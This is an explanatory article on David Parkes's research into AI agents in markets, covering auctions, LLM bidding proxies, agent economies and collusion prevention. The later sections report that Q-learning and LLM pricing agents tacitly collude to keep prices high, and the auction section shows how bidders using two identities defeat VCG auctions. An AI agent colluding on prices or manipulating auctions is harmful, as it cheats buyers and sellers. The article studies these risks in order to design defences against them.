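# David C. Parkes on AI agents in markets and the design of agentic economies

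## Who is David Parkes, and what does he expect AI agents to do in markets?

David C. Parkes is a computer scientist at Harvard University whose research combines artificial intelligence and economics. He joined the faculty in 2001, founded Harvard's EconCS group for research on economics and computer science, and is now dean of the School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS) and George F. Colony Professor of Computer Science. According to Harvard SEAS's *David C. Parkes receives John McCarthy Award*, his early research contributed to the design of combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on packages of items as well as single items. He later worked on markets whose participants and goods change over time, and on using machine learning to design economic systems. In 2026 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gave him its John McCarthy Award, a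 prize for mid-career researchers, for "foundational contributions to the interface of AI and economics". The citation highlights his "pioneering algorithmic mechanisms that ensure efficiency, fairness, and incentive alignment" in high-stakes settings with many agents.

An AI agent here is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, usually on behalf of a person or a firm. Parkes expects such programs to do much of the buying, bidding and negotiating that people now do for themselves. He has made few direct public statements on the subject, chiefly a magazine interview about a 2015 paper and a lecture in August 2026. Both use some economics terms.

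### Mechanisms and truthful bids

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome and payments. The usual example is an auction, which uses bids to determine a winner and a price. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose such rules so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome.

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Ann values an item at 10, Ben values it at 8, and both bid those amounts, Ann wins, pays 8 and comes out 2 ahead. Bidding 9 would change nothing for her, because her own bid does not set her price, and bidding 7 would lose her the item. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to him. The same reasoning holds whatever the other person bids, so neither needs to predict the other's bid. Economists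 call a mechanism incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting its preferences truthfully, and the second-price auction is the textbook example.

If the winner pays her own bid instead, Ann gains nothing by bidding 10, so she wants to bid only slightly more than Ben. She and Ben each have to guess what the other will bid.

### Machina economica

Parkes applied this way of thinking to machines in "Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence", a paper he published in *Science* in July 2015 with Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. Textbook economics relies on *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always picks the option that serves him best. In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*, Parkes said that AI researchers are in effect trying to build a "synthetic homo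 economicus". He calls the result *machina economica*.

Emotion, social pressure and cognitive bias pull human choices away from what economic theory predicts, but a program built to maximise a stated objective need not share any of these. A theory that predicts shoppers badly could therefore predict shopping software rather well. The guarantee behind a second-price auction would also become more useful, since it helps only bidders who act on it and does not protect someone who gets carried away and bids 12 for an item worth 8 to him.

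Parkes was more interested in the consequences for design than in prediction. His example in the interview was the auction for advertising space on Google's search pages. Advertisers once paid whatever they bid, and they soon wrote robots that tried to bid just enough to hold their place. Bids climbed and collapsed in a sawtooth pattern, and the constant revisions overloaded the search engines' systems. Google then began charging each advertiser the next-highest bid, and the cycles settled down.

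The new rule only partly fixes the problem when several places are for sale at once. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks and the place below it 90, a click is worth 10 to an advertiser, and its two rivals bid 8 and 1. An honest bid of 10 wins the top place at 8 a click, for a gain of 200. A bid of 5 wins the lower place at 1 a click, for a gain of 810. According to Harvard Magazine, the new rule made second-guessing one's rivals less useful and made it sensible for advertisers to be straightforward about what they would pay, but the second claim does not always hold, as this example shows. Still, the episode is a good illustration of what Parkes wants to do, because changing the payment rule changed how the robots behaved without any change to the robots themselves.

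He imagined the same kind of software working for ordinary buyers, and asked how norms would change if for every purchase "I let my software agent talk to your software agent." The magazine cited estimates that algorithms already drove more than 70 percent of US stock-market trades.

Parkes expected AI to depart from perfect rationality, in different ways from people. Some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time, and machines also lack common sense. In 2011, for example, a price war between two sellers' programs pushed an out-of-print biology text about flies to $23 million on Amazon. An agent that reasons well can still do damage. Parkes described one that buys up a drug hoping to profit later, which leaves a patient without it, and he asked who would be liable.

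In 2015 this was mostly a forecast about programs explicitly written to optimise. Today's agents run largely on large language models (LLMs), which learn from human text and might have picked up human irrationality from it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey that Parkes did not co-write, cites several recent experiments in which LLMs behaved consistently with expected utility maximisation, meaning that they chose as if weighing the worth of each outcome by its probability. These results favour *machina economica*, though some of the resemblance may be imitation, since the models' training data includes economics textbooks.

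The same survey raises a difficulty that matters more for Parkes. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, much as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every contingency, so even if an agent is optimising something, nobody can be sure what. Incentive compatibility does not help, because it gives the agent a reason to report its own values truthfully, whatever they are. If those differ from its owner's values, the auction will choose an outcome that is efficient for the wrong values.

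### From one agent to millions

Parkes gave his award lecture, "From Intelligent Agents to Agent Societies", at IJCAI in Bremen on 19 August 2026. In his abstract for IJCAI's *Invited Talks* (2026), he recalls that John McCarthy helped to found AI by asking how to build an intelligent agent, and writes that the question now is how to build societies of them. According to the German Informatics Society's conference diary, *IJCAI 2026* (2026), he asked the audience to assume that we can build generally intelligent agents, then asked "What comes next?" and answered "Multi-Agent AI", the branch of AI that deals with many agents interacting.

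Even very capable AI agents may compete for the same things, so there have to be rules that determine who gets what. Parkes holds that these rules matter as much as the agents' ability.

To show the audience one such set of rules, he explained combinatorial auctions using Bremen specialities, including Beck's beer, Hachez chocolate and Knipp, a local dish of meat and oats. An example with invented numbers shows why bidders in these auctions can bid on packages of goods. Suppose a diner values Knipp alone at 5 and beer alone at 3, but the two together at 10. If the auctioneer sells the Knipp first, the diner has to decide how far above 5 to bid before she knows whether she will get the beer. If she pays 7 and then loses the beer, she has overpaid by 2. A single bid of 10 for the pair removes that risk.

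The fullest account of the lecture's wider picture is second-hand. It comes from 林 (2026), *從《鉛筆》寓言看AI未來*, a Chinese-language news summary compiled from foreign press reports, so the wording below is not Parkes's own. He built the talk around "I, Pencil", a 1958 essay by Leonard Read that the economist Milton Friedman made famous on television in 1980. Thousands of people help make an ordinary pencil, and no one directs them. Prices, specialisation and incentives coordinate their work. Parkes compared this with a future in which millions of AI agents have to coordinate their activities.

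Parkes defined an agent society, in 林's rendering, as a society of millions of AI modules, each with its own abilities, goals and purposes. His example was automated science, in which separate agents would search the literature, analyse data and run experiments. He pointed to similar early systems in software development, where products from companies such as Cursor, Cognition, Anthropic and OpenAI split a complex job among several agents, but he regards these as the result of trial-and-error engineering, with little science behind them yet. He also expects AI to use resources more efficiently and to move from dependence on any single model towards modular, decentralised systems.

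Those coding systems differ from the society Parkes has in mind in more than scale. Agents that divide up one company's programming task all serve the same customer, while the logger and the graphite miner who help make a pencil each work for their own wages, and the price system has to coordinate their separate interests. Parkes's definition refers to different goals and purposes, so it describes a society like the pencil makers', where mechanism design can help.

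The pencil comparison leaves out the step in which an agent acting for someone else finds out what that person wants, since a graphite miner already knows roughly what he wants.

### An agent for everyone

In the 1980s, researchers already imagined software that would represent people in commerce, learn their preferences and negotiate for them. Language models have made the idea far more practical, and Parkes now expects that everyone may have a personal agent that gradually learns its owner's preferences, priorities and goals. According to 林's report of the lecture, Parkes named two obstacles, scaling and privacy.

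Personal agents are hard to scale because each one has to suit its owner. Developers know how to train one general model and offer it to millions of users, but Parkes thinks they cannot yet tailor it well to each person through long interaction. A good personal agent would have to learn from years of small pieces of evidence about its owner.

Privacy becomes a problem as soon as the agent deals with other agents, because it may reveal the knowledge of its owner's finances, health and habits that makes it useful. In a market, such a leak can directly cost the owner money. If Ann's agent reveals in a negotiation that she would pay up to 10, she will probably pay close to 10. Even the second-price auction protects her only while the seller cannot read her bid, since a seller who sees the 10 can plant a false rival bid of 9.99 and take nearly all of her gain. So an agent has to know a great deal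 about its owner but disclose very little of it, and the more it knows, the more harm a leak can do. Parkes conceded that the field still lacks technical methods even for specifying what it would mean to control such an agent.

### Asking fewer questions

Parkes has done experimental work on one part of this, how an agent learns what its owner wants. This is a case of preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants by asking a limited number of questions. It quickly gets hard in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on packages of items. Six items make 64 possible packages, counting the empty one, and 20 items make more than a million, too many for anyone to price one by one.

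Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, with Parkes as one of the four authors, tried to shorten the questioning by letting people answer in ordinary language. Each bidder in their design has a proxy, a program that asks her questions and bids for her, and the auctioneer talks only to the proxies. A proxy keeps a list $B$ of packages with a value for each. Any package $b$ then counts as worth the best listed package that it contains:

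$$v(b) = \max_{b' \in B,\ b' \subseteq b} v(b')$$

If the list has an iPad at 300 dollars and an iPad with a stylus at 380, the proxy values an iPad with headphones at 300 until it learns otherwise.

The auction runs in rounds, following a design that Parkes published with Sébastien Lahaie in 2004. The auctioneer collects the lists and computes an allocation and prices at which, according to the lists, every bidder gets a package she would choose. He then asks each proxy whether its bidder really is satisfied. If a bidder isn't, her proxy must submit an improved list, and the auctioneer computes again. If the answers are truthful and every revision adds information, the process ends at the allocation with the highest total value.

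The proxies differ in how they improve their lists. The classical proxy, which served as the benchmark, shows its bidder the prices and asks whether she would prefer a different package. If so, it asks what that package is worth to her, then asks again with one item after another removed to find out which items matter. This method learns her values exactly, but each entry on the list can take as many value questions as there are items, which is a lot to ask of a person.

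Huang and colleagues brought in the language model by degrees:

- The simplest version lets the model choose which of the standard questions to ask next.
- A stronger version also has the model guess the value of every package that the proxy has not asked about. It cuts each guess to 75 percent, since an overestimate could leave the bidder paying more than a package is worth to her.
- The third version does all this and opens with one free-form question, which the model composes itself.

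They tested the proxies in three small auctions (donated electronics, jams and chutneys, scooters and bicycles) with six items each. A language model simulated the 27 bidders, who were in groups of three. It wrote a description of each bidder's tastes, assigned dollar values to some packages, and then answered the proxy's questions in character. They measured efficiency, the total value of what the bidders received as a share of the most any allocation could have given them.

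The classical proxy needed ten interactions with its bidder to reach 75 percent efficiency, and the simplest LLM version needed about as many. The version that also guessed the answers to questions nobody had asked needed four. The version that opened by asking the bidder to say in her own words what she wanted needed two, which is where the paper's figure of "five times fewer queries" comes from. Having a language model pick the questions saved nothing, so the savings came from the guesses and then from the opening question.

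Guesses alone do not reach the best allocation, so Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid. It uses the third version for the first ten rounds, then switches to classical questioning and gradually phases out the guesses. Its efficiency rose as fast as the LLM proxy's at the start, and it later reached full efficiency. It took about ten more steps than the classical proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly, partly because the model sometimes wastes questions.

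These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a very controlled test with no human participants. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, played both the proxies and the bidders, so when a proxy guessed well what its bidder would pay for a chutney, it was in a sense guessing what it would have said itself. The researchers found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash arrived at broadly similar values from the same descriptions, but that doesn't show that people would value the items the same way. The simulated bidders were also more consistent than people, because the software fixed each one's values in advance and made sure that a bigger package was never worth less than a smaller one inside it. An unsure or inconsistent shopper would be harder to predict. However, GPT-4o-mini was weak by current standards, and a better model might well guess better.

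The number of interactions is also only a rough measure of effort. A yes-or-no question about a package counts as one interaction, and so does an open-ended request to describe your tastes, which may take several minutes to answer well. Only an experiment with people could show whether two interactions of the new kind are less tiring than ten of the old, and Huang and colleagues list such an experiment as future work. Similarly, in a companion paper, *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Parkes, Ermis Soumalias and four others note how carefully an existing system for assigning students to courses was tested before adoption, and they call for the same care before any LLM version is deployed.

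The method also does not yet scale to large auctions, because the guessing proxies work through every possible package, which is feasible for 64 packages but not for a million. Parkes's lecture raises a different scaling problem, the difficulty of tailoring agents to very many people. The experiment does not address that problem, because each of its proxies starts from nothing and learns about one person during a single sale.

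The experiment assumes that everyone tells the truth, which is its most important gap for a market of self-interested agents. In this auction, the price of a package equals the value that the bidder's own proxy has reported for it, so Ann, reporting 10, would pay 10. Like any bidder who pays her own bid, she has a strong reason to understate her value, so the mechanism is not incentive compatible. Huang and colleagues defend the assumption as the normal starting point in research on this type of auction, and they note that governments often use formats that do not reward honesty, for the sake of simplicity. They also suggest that free-form language may discourage manipulation because it is hard even to define a profitable lie. That seems optimistic, since a bidder can understate her interest in the iPad to her proxy without having such a definition.

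The experiment does not address privacy. Each LLM proxy keeps a full plain-language transcript of what its bidder has told it and sends the auctioneer a list of what the bidder would pay.

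## Why does he think capable agents also need well-designed rules?

In the abstract of his Bremen lecture, posted on IJCAI's invited talks page, Parkes writes that "collective intelligence does not emerge from capable agents alone". He argues it also depends on the mechanisms, incentives and institutions that govern how the agents interact. An institution here means a lasting arrangement such as a currency, a court or a standard contract.

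The argument starts from private information. Suppose several delivery firms want the same loading bay. It should go to the firm that needs it most, but only each firm's own agent knows how badly that firm needs it. The operator has to ask the agents, and each has a reason to misstate its firm's need because the answers determine who gets the bay. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design*, a review that Parkes co-wrote, that the rule determines whether agents overstate or understate. If the highest bidder wins at a price fixed in advance, bidders overstate. If the winner pays its own bid, they understate. Under the second-price rule, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to do either.

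Giving every firm a better agent can make the outcome worse or better, depending on the rule. If the operator believes whoever claims the greatest need, a better agent argues more convincingly for a delivery that could have waited. Under the second-price rule, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating, so it uses its extra ability to work out what the bay is worth to the firm.

Rules also matter when nobody is hiding anything. Tacchetti and colleagues use the example of a fish stock that replenishes itself at a fixed rate. Each boat gains from a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if every boat takes more. Better fishing agents would deplete the stock sooner, even if they could all see it happening.

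A third difficulty arises after a deal, when one side knows more than the other about whether the work was done properly. In 林's report of the lecture, Parkes says that unequal information makes trust hard to build in an agent society, which will therefore need reliable agreements or contracts. For example, an agent that buys a data analysis from another agent may be unable to check it on delivery, but their contract could hold back half the fee until the results have been replicated, so that careless work would cost the seller money.

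Parkes argues that the rules matter as much as the agents' ability, a stronger claim than that rules matter somewhat, which few people dispute. Testing his claim requires experiments that change the rules while keeping the agents the same.

### An honest auction and how to cheat it

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price idea to several items. Each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders.

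As an illustration with invented numbers, take an auction of two items. A values the pair at 10 and has no use for either item alone. B wants only the first item and values it at 6, and C wants only the second and values it at 7. B and C together get 13 of value from the items, more than A's 10, so they win. Without B, the auctioneer would have sold the pair to A, and the other bidders would have had 10 of value between them. With B present they have only C's 7. The same reasoning gives C's price:

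$$p_B = 10 - 7 = 3, \qquad p_C = 10 - 6 = 4$$

As in a second-price auction, the price B pays does not depend on its own bid, so B cannot do better than bidding its true value of 6.

Now let B and C both bid 10. Judging by the bids, the others could get a total value of 10 without B, and they still get 10 with B present because C bids 10. B therefore pays nothing, and by the same reasoning neither does C. The seller's revenue drops from 7 to zero, although A would have paid up to 10.

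In that case the right bidders still win. But suppose B and C value their items at only 2 and 3, so that A should get the pair. If B and C both bid 10, they take the items for nothing, and goods worth 10 to A go to bidders who value them at 5 in total. B is taking a risk, because if C bids its true value of 3, B wins and pays 7 for an item it values at 2.

A single bidder with two accounts avoids that risk. Someone who values the pair at 5 can register once as B and once as C, bid 10 under each name and win both items for free. So rules that make honest bidding the best strategy for each bidder can still fail when bidders work together or when one bidder uses two identities. Software can easily open a second account, so this weakness is likely to matter more among AI agents than in a sale where the auctioneer knows every bidder.

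### Searching for rules with neural networks

VCG maximises the total value of the outcome, but there is no comparable recipe for maximising a seller's revenue when there is more than one item. The economist Roger Myerson solved the one-item case in 1981. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a March 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues, with Parkes as last author, reports that the best honest auction was still unknown even for two items and two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

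Parkes and several colleagues therefore began training neural networks to find good auctions, an approach they call differentiable economics. Their best-known system, RegretNet, takes everyone's bids as input and has two parts. One outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, constrained so that no item can be sold twice. The other outputs what fraction, between 0 and 1, each bidder must pay of her bid for what she receives, so she never pays more than she bid.

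Training maximises average revenue over a large sample of simulated bidders. On its own this would produce an auction that simply charges everyone her full bid, and real bidders would respond by lying. So the researchers add a penalty for regret, which is the most a bidder could gain on average by misreporting her values:

$$\text{regret}_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{b_i} u_i(b_i, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})\Big]$$

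Here $v_i$ is bidder $i$'s true value, $b_i$ is the value she reports, $v_{-i}$ is the others' honest reports, and $u_i$ is her gain measured by her true value. Suppose Ann values an item at 10 and Ben values it at 8. Ann's regret is about 2 if the winner pays her own bid and zero under the second-price rule.

The program estimates regret by holding the network fixed and adjusting a bidder's report step by step in whichever direction raises her gain, until it finds roughly the best lie. It then changes the network to reduce her gain from that lie, while keeping revenue as high as it can.

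Regret gets close to zero this way but does not reach it. Curry and colleagues warn that even a small reward for lying may greatly change how people bid, and that the search may miss rare combinations of values for which lying is very profitable. This seems especially worrying in a market of AI agents, since a strong optimiser is good at finding such cases.

GemNet, a 2024 system by Tonghan Wang and others, removes the incentive for individual bidders to lie. It offers each bidder a menu of packages and prices that depends only on the other bids, then gives her whichever entry is best according to her own report. She cannot change the menu by lying, and she can only end up with a worse choice from it. Two bidders may still choose the same item. Training makes such clashes rare, and a second step then adjusts the prices until no clash is possible. That step requires some heavy optimisation,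 but the designers found that they could leave most of the trained choices alone. Together with other shortcuts, this cut the running time by more than 99.99 percent in some settings.

These are real advances on a hard problem, but GemNet's guarantee, like VCG's, covers only one bidder lying at a time, so it does not rule out the trick with two accounts. Most of the methods also assume hundreds of thousands of examples of what bidders are willing to pay, which a new market won't have. Curry and colleagues knew of no important market that ran on a very general method of this kind. In the nearest commercial success they cite, Yahoo optimised just one parameter of its advertising auctions and raised its revenue by millions of dollars.

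### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested whether market rules could make weak agents perform better. Parkes is not an author, but several authors are at Harvard, and the senior author, Yilun Du, teaches at the school where Parkes is dean.

Every agent in their system is the same language model with different instructions, which determine when it may act and what it does. Each also has a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. At every step of a task, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward the task produces.

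Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier act in turn with bids of 2, 3 and 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 3, the executor pays 3 and receives 4, and the verifier pays 4 and receives 10. All three make a profit, although only the verifier collects the reward. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4.

Every agent pays rent between tasks, and the system deletes any agent whose balance has fallen below zero. It replaces the deleted agents with slightly altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones.

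On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B started at 15.9 percent accuracy. After practice, it averaged 43.9 percent across runs and reached 57.0 percent in the best one. A single agent using the same model, with no limits on its role or output length, scored 51.9 percent, so a typical market improved with practice but still did worse than the single agent.

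The researchers also removed the rules one at a time, on a test made up of questions about company filings:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No copies of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |

In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, John (2026) correctly reports that performance generally fell when the team removed parts of the market such as the auction. But the auction accounts for only 4.5 points of the average, while correcting failed agents accounts for 26.5. Most of the benefit came from the rules about which agents survive and multiply. Those rules also change the agents' instructions, so the experiment does not hold the agents constant, even though the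 underlying model stays the same.

A more capable agent did not take over the market either. When Qi and colleagues added one with access to every tool, its copies multiplied for a while and then fell back to one, while some of the specialists kept growing in number.

The main limitation for Parkes's purposes is that these agents could not cheat. When an agent enters, the system sets its bid just above the highest rival bid, so that it gets at least one try. The bid then stays fixed, and no agent has an owner with its own interests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rules can help agents coordinate, but it reveals almost nothing about how to keep rival agents honest. It was also small, with 10 to 17 agents, and the team has not yet compared the market with a single model given the same amount of computation.

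### A market with and without prices

In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan describe a simulation that comes closer to a market with separate interests. Customers with hidden preferences over six attributes looked for contractors, and both sides had to find a match good enough. Language models helped at first. They matched customers better from free-text descriptions than a standard form did, mostly because they read the text well. Asking follow-up questions added little.

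Then Imas and Krishnan gave every customer an agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and net welfare dropped by 88 percent. Each agent did what its owner would want by contacting many contractors, but the messages took almost no effort to send and used up contractors' attention, which other customers needed. Introducing money and prices recovered most of the loss, because an agent could signal how much its owner wanted a match without messaging everyone. With 100 customers and 100 contractors, there are 10,000 possible conversations, but only 200 participants need to look at a price.

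Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, cites the study as a vivid demonstration that institutions matter as much to machines as to people. The study fits Parkes's claim better than Economy of Minds does, because prices changed the result without making the agents more capable. But Imas and Krishnan chose how much attention the contractors had, and a different choice would have produced a different number. The 88 percent is therefore best read as an example of how bad congestion can get.

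The same pattern appears in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. A search page is simpler than a VCG auction, but it is also part of the market's design. Consumers did better when the platform gave their agents the three best-matching businesses than when the agents had to write search queries and page through the results.

The rules may not need to be elaborate. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies a market in which AI agents bid to carry out a user's task and the winner's own bid sets the price. Such an auction can pick the wrong winner. If Ann values an item at 10 but bids 6, and Ben values it at 8 and bids 7, Ben wins and 2 of value is lost. In simulations built on a large dataset about language models, however, the losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case, which removes much of the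 reason for using more complex auctions. This weakens the case for Parkes's more intricate designs but not his general claim that capable agents need well-designed rules, since someone still has to choose the simple auction and run it.

### What if the agents are not rational?

The guarantees of mechanism design suit *machina economica*, but language models may not behave like it. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh raise this objection in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They cite tests of strategic reasoning in which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33 percent better than guessing, and others in which almost every model barely beat guessing at maximising a firm's profit. They also cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences, without which an agent has no true value to report.

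Hadfield and Koh point out that when agents depart slightly from rationality, prices still reflect what people want if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. But agents may share a bias, such as one towards a particular marketplace, or a third party may manipulate many of them at once. Prices then no longer carry the information that Parkes's pencil makers depend on.

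The test scores are the weakest part of this objection because they come from models much less capable than today's. Shared bias is harder to dismiss, because a more capable model can still be biased and millions of people may use the same model.

The best reply is to design the rules around how participants actually behave instead of assuming they are rational. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment that did this with people. Four players repeatedly received coins and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew before a planner shared it out. One player could receive 10 coins a round and the others as few as 2. When the planner shares the pool equally, people soon learn to contribute little and rely on what others put in, and the pool collapses.

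The researchers recorded people playing under existing rules and voting on which rules they preferred. They trained neural networks to imitate this behaviour, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to find the sharing rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. This rule paid players according to the share of their own coins they contributed, so someone who gave 1 coin out of 2 earned as much credit as someone who gave 5 out of 10. It returned very little to those who gave a small share. New groups of human players preferred it to the alternatives the researchers had devised and to sharing by human planners.

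The approach did not require assuming that the players were rational. It should also suit AI agents, and data about them would be much cheaper to collect because a designer can run the same model through a trial market thousands of times. This is an extrapolation from votes cast by people.

Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that a designer needs a good model of behaviour to find new rules, but has data only on behaviour under the old ones. One team alternated between designing new rules and collecting new data, and needed about seven rounds to beat strong rules designed by people. With AI agents, the designer might have to start again whenever a developer releases a new model. Participants who know that their behaviour will shape the next set of rules may also change it on purpose, and the review offers no guarantee against that.

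## What does his work say about collusion and instability among trading agents?

Two bidders can defeat a VCG auction by coordinating their bids, and sellers can harm buyers in a similar way if they all keep their prices high. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing programs hold prices above the competitive level, even if no one agreed to it or told them to. Parkes addressed this problem in a 2022 paper on how an online marketplace could prevent it. He has said very little about instability, in which prices swing or collapse because programs react to one another.

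### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two sellers each earn 5 per round while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes all the customers and earns 10 in that round. The other then permanently cuts its price, and neither earns anything afterwards.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller cares about later rounds. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives the next round relative to the present one. The round after that counts for $\delta^2$, and so on. Keeping the high price is then worth

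$$5 + 5\delta + 5\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-\delta}$$

and undercutting is worth 10. Keeping the price high pays when $5/(1-\delta) \ge 10$, which means $\delta \ge 1/2$. In other words, the high price can last if the next round counts for at least half as much as the present one.

The sellers can collude without communicating if each watches the other's prices, punishes an undercut, and expects the other to do the same.

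Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. If five sellers share the same 10, each earns only 2 at the high price, and $\delta$ must be at least 0.8. Poor information also makes collusion harder, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows in a similar model. If a rival notices an undercut only half the time, the two-seller threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

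The calculation proves only that high prices can last. Low prices can last too, so it was unclear whether pricing programs would reach high prices or low ones. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in a simulation that simple learning programs reach high prices and defend them.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two stations, and by 9 percent in all markets with more than one station. A later version of the study, which Keppo and colleagues cite, found that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted. That pattern fits collusion well, since one station can't keep prices high alone.

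### Training a marketplace to prevent collusion

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), Brero, Lepore, Parkes and a colleague asked what a marketplace such as Amazon could do about such collusion. They noted that antitrust law probably doesn't cover it, because the programs learn to collude from their profits and never make an explicit agreement. But a marketplace can use its "buy box", which determines which sellers a shopper sees.

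Their simulated market had two sellers with similar but not identical products. Making one unit cost each of them 1, and each could choose among five prices from 0.95 to 2.10. The sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price it might charge, given both sellers' last prices. With five prices each, that makes 25 situations and 125 entries. A seller began by picking prices at random, and only gradually came to favour the price with the highest entry. After each round it updated the entry it had used:

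$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow 0.85\,Q(s,p) + 0.15\,\big[\text{profit} + 0.95 \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the pair of last prices, $p$ is the price the seller chose, and $s'$ is the new pair. The 0.95 is the $\delta$ from the earlier calculation, so these sellers were very patient. Because the table's values depend on the rival's last price, a seller can learn to punish an undercut.

The platform set a price threshold, showed shoppers every seller at or below it, and hid the rest, who then sold nothing. Earlier researchers had designed rules by hand that showed only the cheapest seller. Those rules lowered prices but took away shoppers' choice.

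To find a good threshold, the researchers trained a neural network in episodes with two phases. For the first 50,000 rounds, the sellers learned about the platform's current rule, still picking most of their prices at random, and the network received no reward. Then, for 30 rounds, the sellers stopped learning and always charged the price with the highest entry. In these rounds, the network's reward was the consumer surplus, which is the value shoppers get from their purchases minus what they pay. The network therefore learned from the prices sellers charged after adapting to the rule, not from their first reactions. Versions that instead rewarded the network in every round did no better than the best handmade rule.

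The trained rules brought consumer surplus close to its maximum of about 0.94. The platform ended up showing both sellers, each charging about 1.24, the lowest price above cost. By the paper's formula, surplus would be about 0.41 if both charged 1.81, the next-to-highest price, and 0.77 if both charged 1.24 but the platform hid one of them.

These rules prevent collusion, but the threshold also worked as a price cap. With the same costs and demand, ordinary competition between two sellers gives a price of about 1.47, because each has some customers who prefer its product. The threshold pushed the price well below that. Sellers in the model have no overheads and can't leave, so the model can't show whether a cap this tight would drive them away.

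A cap also fails when costs change. A fixed threshold trained for a cost of 1 hid every seller when costs rose to 1.38 or 1.67, so shoppers had nothing to buy. Brero and colleagues got much better results from a threshold that varied with the sellers' current prices, after they mixed random prices into its training. This threshold let sellers with higher costs charge more and still held prices down when costs were low. But the platform can't see costs, so two clever sellers might quote high prices to pass for high-cost firms. The simulated sellers were probably too simple to try this.

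The platform didn't need to see inside the sellers' programs, and the training still worked when sellers restarted their learning at random times. But it took 50 million rounds, which would last 95 years even if real sellers changed their prices every minute, so a marketplace would have to train its rule in a simulation and hope that real sellers behave similarly. The simulation was also small, with two sellers and five prices, and its platform was designed only to benefit shoppers, whereas a real platform that takes a percentage of each sale may not want prices to fall.

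### Language models as sellers

Q-learners posed limited practical danger in 2022 because they need long training in each new market and rivals may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models changed this because they are already trained on broad data and a firm can use one to set prices immediately.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that sellers run by large language models quickly reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Harmless-looking phrases in their instructions changed how high the prices went, and a fear of price wars was part of the reason. Parkes is not an author, but the paper thanks him for comments. In a small test by the consultancy Keystone, with eight runs each of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, sellers instead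 gradually settled at competitive prices. AI agents that trade in financial markets may also collude. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which such agents fixed prices for their joint profit in a simulated market.

Most of these experiments use near-identical agents. Keppo and colleagues tested sellers that differ, using the same costs and demand as the 2022 paper. Each round, a language model received its own past prices, sales and profits and its rival's past prices, then set a new price. The researchers made a seller patient or short-sighted by telling it how much to value future profit. They ran each case ten times with a version of the DeepSeek-R1 model, and five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a check. The table gives the average price relative to the competitive price of 1.47.

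| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both patient, told to avoid collusion | not tested | −29% |

Differences between the sellers lowered prices in every case, as the theory predicts. In the DeepSeek runs, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at about 1.60 and ignored attempts to raise the price, so the better-informed seller undercut it. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented stable collusion. A large and a small version of DeepSeek still reached prices 21 percent above the competitive level, with the large one leading and the small one following.

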